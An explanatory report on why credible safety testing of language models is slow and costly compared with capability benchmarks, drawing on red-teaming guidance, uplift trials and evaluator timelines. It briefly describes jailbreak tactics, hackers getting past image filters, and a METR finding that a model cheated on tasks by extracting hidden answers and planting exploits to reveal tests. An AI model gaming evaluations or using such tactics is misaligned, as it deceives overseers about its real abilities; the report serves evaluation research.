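# The Cost and Delay of Credible Safety Evaluation as a Limit on the Search for Safety Training Recipes

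## Training recipes and the two kinds of test they face

Much of the work on a language model's safety happens in post-training, the stage of development that follows pretraining. During pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, is better at chosen skills such as mathematics or programming, and turns some requests down.

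*WildTrace* (2026) lists three techniques as the usual parts of a modern post-training recipe. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to produce similar responses. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a reward for the successful ones, for instance when a program confirms that a maths answer is right. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented post-training project, applied the techniques in that order after a first stage of gathering and cleaning data.

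### What a recipe contains

A recipe specifies a training run in full: the data, the proportions in which it is mixed, the objective, the loss weights and the settings. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models, summarises this as "training data and method". The objective is the behaviour the developer wants more of. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output falls short of the objective, and training lowers it through many small adjustments to the model. Where a recipe combines several losses, the weights set how much each one counts. Settings include the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of passes over the data. The smallest Tülu 3 model, for example, was fine-tuned with a learning rate of five millionths, batches of 128 examples and two passes.

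Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, divide a training recipe into data sources, data processing, the mix across subject areas and the training configuration. They stress that these decisions interact. A learning rate that suits one data mix may work badly with another, so a developer cannot rely on choosing the best option for each ingredient separately and then combining them.

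*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers a practical standard for how detailed a full specification must be. In its set-up, AI agents invent training methods meant to make a model safer. Before each run, the agent must write a short paper that records the objective and loss, the data and how the agent built it, and the training configuration. A separate monitoring model compares this short paper with the code and rejects the method if the paper leaves out anything a reader would need to reproduce the run.

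### Recipe iteration

Nobody can reliably predict from a recipe how good the resulting model will be, so developers find out by trying. They propose a recipe, train a model with it, score the model, and then choose the next recipe. This report calls the loop recipe iteration.

Liu and colleagues write the loop down formally. Call the starting model $M_0$ and the recipe $r$. Training gives a new model, $M(r) = \mathrm{Train}(M_0; r)$, and running that model on a set of benchmarks gives its scores. The recipe and its scores then go into a history $H$ of everything tried so far. The recipe for round $t$ comes from that history and from the set $R$ of recipes on offer:

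$$r_t = \mathrm{Optimizer}(R_{t-1}, H_{t-1})$$

The "optimizer" can be a statistical procedure, an AI agent or a researcher. In each case, the choice in round $t$ uses scores from round $t-1$ and earlier, so any proposal made before those scores arrive is made without the latest evidence.

In Chen and colleagues' version, an agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of past attempts, picks a method and trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the score goes onto the leaderboard before the agent's next proposal. People also run this loop. To choose the data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took a small base mix of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time (maths, code, safety and so on), trained a model on each combination and checked which scores changed.

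Proposing a safety training recipe is cheap. Training a model with it costs more, and scoring that model can cost very little or a great deal, depending on what the developer wants to know.

### One change, two tests

A small recipe of the sort described in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses 2,000 fine-tuning examples. Of these, 1,800 are ordinary instructions, such as how to make a tiramisu, and 200 are dangerous queries, such as how to make a bomb, paired with refusals. Refusal examples therefore make up 10 per cent of the data. If a developer raised that share to 20 per cent and kept the total at 2,000, the new recipe would have 400 refusals and 1,600 ordinary examples, so the extra safety data would replace 200 ordinary examples.

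Developers decide how much safety data to include in fine-tuning. Safety prompts account for about 12 per cent of the fine-tuning prompts in Tülu 3 (110,983 of 939,344) and about 5 per cent in the Olmo 3 Instruct mix (110,295 of 2,152,112). The share of refusals is smaller, because the safety sets also contain harmless prompts that the model should answer. Developers usually mix in safety data because further training on a harmless task can weaken refusals the model has already learned. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aims to address this problem. It considers which safety examples to include as well as how many, and both choices are part of the recipe.

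The developer now has two models, one from each recipe, and wants to know two things about them.

One question is whether the new model still solves maths problems. Developers can check this with a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. A common choice is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each model answers the questions, a program compares its final numbers with an answer key, and the score is the percentage correct. Both models face the same questions and answer key, so their scores are directly comparable, apart from some random noise. No one has to read the answers, and the whole test can finish in minutes.

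The other test is whether a determined person can get harmful help from the new model. The developer has no answer key for this test. A person who is refused bomb-making instructions will try again. They may misspell suspicious words, ask for a story in which a character explains the steps, or split the question into pieces that each look innocent. If the model answers, someone has to judge whether the answer would actually help.

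The established way to investigate this is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully to expose its weaknesses. The term began in military war games, where "red teams" played the enemy, and AI testers adopted it from cybersecurity, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants at a CSET workshop on AI testing agreed on little more than that the practice involves adversarial methods. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explains that a benchmark gives every model the same predetermined prompts, while a red team writes prompts for the particular model it is testing and changes them as results come in.

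Red-teamers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts graded as having produced the harmful behaviour. Each team devises its own attempts for the model it is testing, which, as Ofcom points out, makes one exercise difficult to compare with another. This flexibility helps red teams find real weaknesses, but it makes red teaming poorly suited to ranking many recipes, and developers need such comparisons to improve a recipe over repeated trials.

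In a cheap safety test, the developer gives each model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so careful testers add harmless requests to catch over-refusal, which is refusing requests that deserve an answer. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses 420 harmful prompts and 350 benign ones. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) also includes harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

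Evaluators still need a way to identify refusals. A program that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" misses refusals worded differently. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning* therefore uses a judge model, a language model that grades another model's outputs against a rubric. The judge comes from a different model family than the model under test. Evaluators must also decide what the judge should grade. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) separates refusal from harmlessness because a model can answer an alarming request safely, and a count of refusals would mark that answer as a failure.

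### What makes a safety claim credible

The maths score is easy for outsiders to trust because anyone with the model and the questions can repeat the test, and the claim is only about skill at similar problems. The claim that people cannot get dangerous help from a model also covers prompts that nobody has written yet. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The credibility of the safety claim therefore depends on how hard and how well the testers searched for weaknesses.

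Test results depend heavily on whether the adversary adapts. A fixed list of attacks shows how a model handles that list, and a developer who has seen the list can train against it. A real attacker adapts to the model's responses. Ofcom gives the example of testers who notice early on that prompts beginning "tell me a story about" tend to get through, and spend their remaining time on that opening.

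The people judging the answers also need to know the subject. It takes a chemist to judge whether a described chemical procedure would work. Ofcom describes an exercise in which the safety firm ActiveFence tested for hate speech in Bengali, using phrases particular to one strand of Bangladeshi nationalism. A reviewer unfamiliar with that setting could easily miss them. Ofcom reports that even subject experts miss harmful content, and one of its interviewees put the saturation point at about 20 hours of reviewing.

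Coverage is harder to define. Ofcom distinguishes targeted exercises, which probe a harm chosen in advance, from open-ended ones, which look for surprises. A developer who raises the share of refusals in order to address bomb-making will naturally test for bomb-making. But the worrying failure may be one the developer never considered, so a credible test has to include some open-ended searching.

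One argument for some independence from the developer is that a company setting up a red team picks the testers and the scenarios. CSET notes that these choices rest on the company's own predictions about what its model might do, so the test shares the company's blind spots. Incentives also matter, because Ofcom names reassuring customers as a key reason developers red-team. Developers can partly address these problems by hiring outside testers. Fully independent testers face obstacles, since some companies forbid outside red-teaming and may suspend the accounts of people who try it. Outsiders also start with less knowledge of the system than the people who built it.

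All four conditions require people, preparation or negotiation, none of which the maths test needs. Even the Tülu 3 project, which kept a second set of benchmarks hidden during development to check that its gains were real, had no hidden benchmarks for safety, though it had them for every other skill it tracked.

### Cost and latency

Credible safety tests impose two different burdens, cost and latency. Cost is the money, computing and labour a test uses. Latency is the time between having a trained model and having a result that can guide the next choice.

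Adding staff or machines can cut latency without changing the cost. Ofcom's worked example of a red-team exercise assigns ten technologists to the attack phase for five days each, or 50 person-days. One technologist would need ten working weeks to do the same work, for the same total wages. Similarly, for one stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Trying them one after another on 256 GPUs would have taken six days and used the same 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at the report's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

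Spending more money can shorten a test only up to a point. A red team must agree on what it is looking for before it attacks, and must collect answers before it can analyse them. Adaptive testing is partly sequential, because testers choose prompts based on earlier responses, so ten people working for one day do not learn quite what one person learns in ten days. A test can also be cheap but slow, for example if it needs only an afternoon from the one suitable expert, who has no free afternoon until next month.

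### Proxies and reference judgments

A developer who cannot wait for the slow, trusted verdict on every recipe will use a quicker measurement, or proxy, instead. The trusted verdict, called the reference judgment, is the best one available and the one a developer would act on if it came immediately and for free. In the refusal example, the reference judgment is what expert red-teamers conclude about each model, and one proxy is the refusal count on a fixed list. The reference judgment can still be wrong, since red-teamers overlook things, and CSET describes their results as a snapshot under specific conditions.

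To be useful in a search, a proxy has to rank recipes in roughly the same order as the red team does, though its scores need not match. For example, three models might be trained with 5, 10 and 20 per cent refusals. The refusal count may rise from each model to the next, while a red team finds that role-play attacks work equally well on all three and that the third also refuses to answer nurses' questions about overdoses. A search guided by the refusal count would choose the third recipe and then try 30 per cent.

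Capability research also relies on proxies. Small models often score no better than chance on hard benchmarks, so Ettinger and colleagues compare small-scale recipes by how much probability the model gives to the correct written answer, which changes smoothly even when the benchmark score does not. They could check this proxy by running the real benchmarks on dozens of larger models, because those benchmarks are automatic. Checking a safety proxy requires reference judgments on many models, and developers want a proxy because those judgments are expensive and slow. So there is less evidence about safety proxies than about capability proxies, and developers have to use what exists to decide which proxies predict the reference judgments well enough to guide the search.

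## Scoring a capability recipe on a fixed benchmark

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers train a new model in about half an hour, so any test they run on every model has to be quick. A safety recipe can count as a success only if it passes a check that the model has not become much worse at other things. The check uses 700 items: 300 questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects), 200 problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval (a test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count).

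### From trained weights to a score

The evaluator program loads the trained weights and runs the model on each item. For MMLU, the program gives the model the question and four lettered options, then checks which letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability of coming next. For GSM8K, the program takes the last number in the model's written working, removes commas, currency signs and trailing zeros, and checks the result against the key. For IFEval, the program checks each instruction in the prompt, and the model gets credit only if it followed all of them.

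Chen and colleagues drew the items once and reuse them for every model, so nobody has to decide anything between training and scoring. The three tests together take minutes on one GPU. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an accounting of test costs by the EvalEval Coalition, gives a rate of $2.50 an hour for a comparable chip. At that rate, ten minutes would cost about 40 cents.

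The last step is to work out how far the score could be off by chance. If a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ items right, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A model that solves 70 per cent of 200 GSM8K problems has a margin of error of about 6.4 points either way. Chen and colleagues reject a recipe only if the trained model's interval lies entirely below the original model's, so the score must drop by more than the sum of the two margins, about 13 points. For a model that answers 60 per cent of the 300 MMLU questions correctly, the sum is about 11 points. These figures match Chen and colleagues' statement that the check misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

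Other ways of comparing the same answers would detect smaller drops. A standard test of the difference between two scores would detect a fall of about 9 points on GSM8K. Because both models answer the same problems, a developer could also compare them problem by problem. If the models disagreed on 15 per cent of the problems, this comparison would detect a difference of between 5 and 6 points. Adding questions also helps, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many. To detect a 2-point drop under Chen and colleagues' rule, a developer would need about 9,200 of MMLU's 14,042 questions.

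Chen and colleagues accept that their check can rule out a collapse in capability but cannot show that capability is unchanged. The winning recipe against reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) lost 10 points on GSM8K and still passed. IFEval scores fell for the winning recipes against all ten failures they studied, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if the runs were independent, all ten IFEval scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The runs are not fully independent because they share test items, but the pattern still suggests a real loss in instruction-following.

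### Why a hundred questions can replace fourteen thousand

Many benchmark questions add little to a ranking of models. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, cannot distinguish between them. Other questions are nearly redundant with each other, because a model that solves one will almost always solve the rest.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, exploit this with item response theory, a set of statistical models behind standardised exams such as the SAT. The theory describes each question $i$ by a difficulty $\beta_i$ and by a list of numbers $\alpha_i$ for the abilities it calls on. It describes each model $l$ by a matching list of abilities $\theta_l$. The probability of a right answer is then

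$$p_{il} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^\top\theta_l+\beta_i)}$$

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the difficulties and ability demands to published question-by-question results for hundreds of models. They sorted MMLU's questions into 100 clusters with similar values and kept the question nearest the centre of each cluster as an "anchor". Each anchor's weight is proportional to the size of its cluster, so one that represents 280 of 14,000 questions has a weight of 2 per cent. A new model answers only the anchors. Those answers also provide an estimate of the model's abilities, which the formula uses to predict its results on the other questions. The final score combines the weighted anchor results with these predictions.

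This method used 100 questions, 140 times fewer than the full MMLU benchmark, and gave scores within about 2 points of the full result on average. For a model scoring near 60 per cent, a simple random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 4 points on average, and it would take about 400 random questions to match the method's accuracy.

Larger savings are possible when the developer only wants to know where a model ranks. HELM, a collection of language tests from Stanford, could take more than 4,000 GPU-hours for a single model. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, cut this by a factor of up to 200 by testing in stages. Their method first tests a new model on 20 examples. It stops there if the model clearly belongs low in the ranking, and tests only stronger models on samples of 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. It placed seven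 models that were not used in its design close to their full-benchmark ranks. Perlitz and colleagues also found that dropping examples was much safer than dropping whole subject areas.

Even the full benchmark ranks models only approximately. Models with neighbouring ranks in HELM often swapped places under a different sample of examples, and the full test could not reliably identify the best model. This is a problem for a search over recipes, because two recipes applied to the same starting model are likely to produce similar scores.

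*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models' scores must be before a short test ranks them correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method of selecting questions could do this for models 3.5 points apart. With 25 questions, 51 per cent of the comparisons between instruction-tuned models of the same size were unlikely to be preserved. Separating similar models often took 250 questions, and with that many, random selection worked about as well as the more elaborate methods.

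Researchers still disagree about how much carefully selecting questions adds. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) reports that choosing informative questions that do not overlap gave better predictions than earlier methods, except when results from very few models were available. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that a method built on random subsets does best when there are only a few earlier models to learn from and stays competitive when there are thousands.

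Any method that learns from earlier models assumes new models will succeed and fail in similar patterns. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that gets easy questions wrong but hard ones right. A safety recipe could produce such a model, for instance by making it refuse simple chemistry questions. A developer can guard against this by occasionally running the full benchmark, which is still affordable for a static test.

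### Agent tasks cost more and shrink less

The savings are much smaller for agent benchmarks, where a model works through a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The result depends partly on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory and retries.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, shortened these benchmarks by keeping only tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents had solved. The reasoning again comes from item response theory. A task with pass rate $p$ provides information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at one half. The rule removed 44 to 70 per cent of tasks, making the benchmarks about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter, and largely preserved the agents' rankings. Hugging Face puts the reduction at 2 to 3.5 times. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were less accurate, particularly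 when the scaffold changed, so the shortened benchmarks are better for choosing between agents than for measuring how capable an agent is.

The saving is smaller partly because agent benchmarks are already short. The airline section of TAU-bench, a customer-service test, has only 50 tasks, so it can't be cut a hundredfold. The remaining tasks are also expensive, because each one needs a long run of the agent. The table gives Hugging Face's estimates for one evaluation, including GPU and grading costs where they apply.

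| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent on all the airline tasks | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software issues | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general-assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
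| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |

The wide ranges come from differences in model prices, scaffolds and the amount of text each agent reads and writes. Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On one web-navigation benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test reached 40 per cent accuracy, while one that cost $171 reached 42 per cent.

These prices cover a single run, but an agent's results vary from run to run. Hugging Face cites a result on TAU-bench in which success fell from 60 per cent on one run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had an independent 60 per cent chance of solving each task on each run, it would solve fewer than 2 per cent of tasks all eight times. It must therefore solve some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally, and a developer cannot tell which are which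 from a single run. Eight runs would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from about $40,000 to about $320,000, and of one PaperBench evaluation from about $9,500 to about $76,000.

### Limits on computing, and cheating

Developers can save money by stopping each run early, but this can change the result. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the effect of raising the limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI expresses cyber ability as a time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for a task that the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A model that ran out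 of tokens then gets the same zero as one that could not do the task.

The effect varies by test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind part of AISI's study, reports tests with higher limits than evaluators typically use. Average scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath (expert-level maths problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions across many subjects). They rose by only 0.3 and 1.3 points on two software benchmarks, where the usual limits were already generous.

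Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. If recipes differ in the same way, a low token limit could hide the advantage of a recipe that makes a model better at long tasks. Removing the limit is expensive, though. A run with 50 million input tokens would cost $750 at the $15 per million that Hugging Face lists for Claude Opus 4.1, before any discount for repeated text, and McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition.

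Even with enough tokens and runs, a model can pass a task without doing it. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

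METR's time horizon uses a 50 per cent chance of success, so its figures are not comparable with AISI's. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, partly because of the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

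GSM8K can be scored without reviewing runs for cheating, but METR could not answer its main question from automatic pass marks alone. Its staff had to decide what counted as cheating and how to treat the affected runs, and those decisions changed the result more than twentyfold.

Long tasks also set a minimum waiting time. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours for each of its 75 competitions, so even a developer with 75 GPUs, who could run them all at once, would wait a day for the result. Capability and safety tests therefore differ most in cost and delay when a recipe targets skills that a static test can measure, because a usable score then arrives in minutes for less than a dollar. A developer trying to improve day-long agent work waits much longer, pays thousands of dollars and may need people to examine suspicious runs, which brings the capability test much closer to a safety test.

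## The hours, money and weeks that human safety testing takes

Unlike a day-long agent benchmark, where the delay is computing time, a human safety test is delayed mostly because some people cannot start until others have finished.

Ofcom describes a hypothetical case in which a social media company wants to know whether its new chatbot will produce content that encourages eating disorders. The test takes a team of 12 people 143 person-days. Assembling the team takes 5 working days, agreeing on what to look for takes 6, writing scenarios takes 7, attacking the chatbot takes 5, analysing the results takes 10 and drafting the report takes 5. If each phase starts when the previous one ends, the company waits 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks. The attack takes only one of those weeks, so doubling the number of attackers would save two or three days at most. Ofcom's total excludes computing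 and the cost of repairing the chatbot, and none of the six phases is a retest of the repaired version.

A developer comparing several recipes could use the same team, definitions and scenarios for every model, so the 43 person-days and 18 working days they take would be needed only once. The attack, analysis and report have to be redone for each model, and take the other 100 person-days and 20 working days. Each further recipe would therefore take about four weeks, or three if the team skipped the written report. Ofcom expects teams to cost less as they gain practice.

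### Which steps have to wait

Recruiting evaluators comes first, and it can take as long as the test. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the EU's guidance for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Under the Code, outside evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, secure ways of handling information, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. A company may go without them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable.

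Some tests need a government partner. Anthropic works with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear risks. To protect secrets, the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can act on this feedback, but it gives little help in deciding which training examples to change.

Testers then have to agree on what counts as a failure. The organisers of a public red-teaming event at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference had no standard definition, so they settled on behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model should behave (CSET, 2024). Participants also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad answers, because a prompt that doesn't produce one on the first try may do so on the next. If a prompt produces a bad answer one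 time in ten, a tester needs 29 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

Software can handle the repetition, but at DEF CON a team of judges still worked through the weekend evaluating every report by hand. In Ofcom's example, a team sends a chatbot 10,000 prompts and automatic classifiers sort the answers. People reading those answers at a minute each would need about 167 hours. If each reviewer stopped at the saturation point of about 20 hours that one of Ofcom's interviewees described, the job would take nine reviewers.

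Developers have to wait for the grades before they can repair a model, and every repair produces a new model to test. Ofcom recommends a fresh assessment after each major change. It cites a 2023 exercise by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to show that repairs can fail. NewsGuard found that chatbots from OpenAI and Google still produced false narratives to the same degree five months after both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards.

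### What the testers' time costs

In 2024, Ofcom found that no company disclosed the full cost of a red-team exercise, and the partial figures it found concern older models. OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each over the six months before release, at a reported rate of about $100 an hour. That comes to 500 to 2,000 hours and about $50,000 to $200,000 in total. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers (people who do short tasks through online platforms) $15 to $20 an hour and took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attacks. Google's exercises typically lasted six weeks to three months.

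A large developer could easily afford fees like these for one model. Repeating a six-month exercise for every recipe would be much harder.

Companies can also pay testers by result. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, worked with the security firm HackerOne to reward outside hackers for each weakness they found in its generative AI features. Snap first gave them about a hundred descriptions of images that its rules prohibit. One of Snap's safety staff said that many of the hackers knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity and persistence. A bounty saves the company from paying for fruitless hours, but it makes safety training recipes hard to compare. If hackers earn fewer rewards for testing one model than another, that model may be safer, or its testers may have been less persistent.

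Tests of recent models for biological risks use fewer people with rarer skills. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic recruited 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology. Some worked with the model and the rest had only the internet. Each had up to 20 hours over three days to write a detailed report on a novel biological workflow. Several experts graded the reports. At the rate OpenAI reportedly paid for testing GPT-4, the participants' time alone would cost up to $40,000.

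The people with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, although the graders did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, which is unsurprising with such small groups. If each group had ten people, the trial would usually miss a difference between two models smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. Two safety recipes applied to the same starting model will seldom differ by that much.

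In another of Anthropic's trials, experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18. People using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, those using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Groups with more time had fewer failures, so Opus 4.5 may have been the most helpful model, or its users may have done better because they had the longest to check their work. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions may explain some of the differences.

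Anthropic also ran these trials, and a red-teaming exercise with more than a dozen biology and biosecurity specialists, on an earlier version of Opus 4.6 than the one it released. Anthropic says it did this because the tests take so long. The earlier version had no safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Anthropic then compared the two versions on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous capabilities were similar. Its claim about the released model therefore depends on the automated tests as well as the trials and red-teaming.

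Time pressure affected the quick tests too, leading Anthropic's staff to use Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment this way, but considers the risk small in this case.

### Testing whether a model helps a novice in the laboratory

An expert can judge whether a model's advice is correct, but it is harder to know whether a beginner could use it. The most direct way to find out is to have beginners try it in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

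Participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus that is not known to cause disease. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. Participants attended 37 on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours. At the $15 to $20 an hour that Anthropic paid its crowdworkers, their wages would come to between $340,000 and $450,000, not counting the cost of the laboratory and its staff. More staff could not have shortened the trial much, because cells take time to grow and participants had to grow them successfully before trying to produce the virus.

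Four participants with models (5.2 per cent) finished all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) of those without. Question-and-answer benchmarks had suggested that the models would help a great deal. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on such tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which a leading model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Predictions were also far too high. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4 per cent of participants with models would finish, against 18.8 per cent of those without. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected 27 and 12 per cent.

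The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. An analysis added after the trial estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

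Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate the help a novice gets because experts write the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The results were very different when novices did biology on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

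Benchmark scores predicted the outcome well in that study, but the outcome was itself a score on benchmark questions. The studies used several of the same models, so a likely reason for the difference is the practical work, which a beginner has to learn by hand and by eye.

| Trial | People | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 153 novices | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks | 4 of 77 finished with models, 5 of 76 without |
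| Computer-based biology (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Novel biological workflows (Anthropic) | 20 molecular biology PhDs | Up to 20 hours each over 3 days | About twice the score with the model |
| Virology protocol (Anthropic) | PhD-level experts | 3 days | 6.6 critical failures out of 18 with the model |

None of these trials compared safety recipes. Hong and colleagues used models without their usual safety classifiers, so they measured what the models could contribute but not how well safeguards would have held. In the computer-based study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

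A developer could adapt the laboratory trial to compare two recipes by giving each group a different model. If 6.6 per cent of people finish with one model and 13.2 per cent with the other, the developer would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The results would also come late. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. Their participants had started with Claude Opus 4.

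### How long outside testers get

A developer's own staff can start testing early and continue after release, but outside testers depend on the developer for access and usually get it shortly before launch.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, evaluators should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. For most serious risks and methods, the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for all of this work. This is guidance, and companies may justify a different period.

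Published access periods are mostly shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them from developers' and testers' reports. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives the periods for the main independent testers.

| Model and release date | Tester | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
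| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
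| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these periods reaches 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest, with METR receiving a first version four weeks before release and working on it for three weeks. The list includes only cases with published figures, so it may not be typical. Some entries show how long a tester had access, and others show how long the work took.

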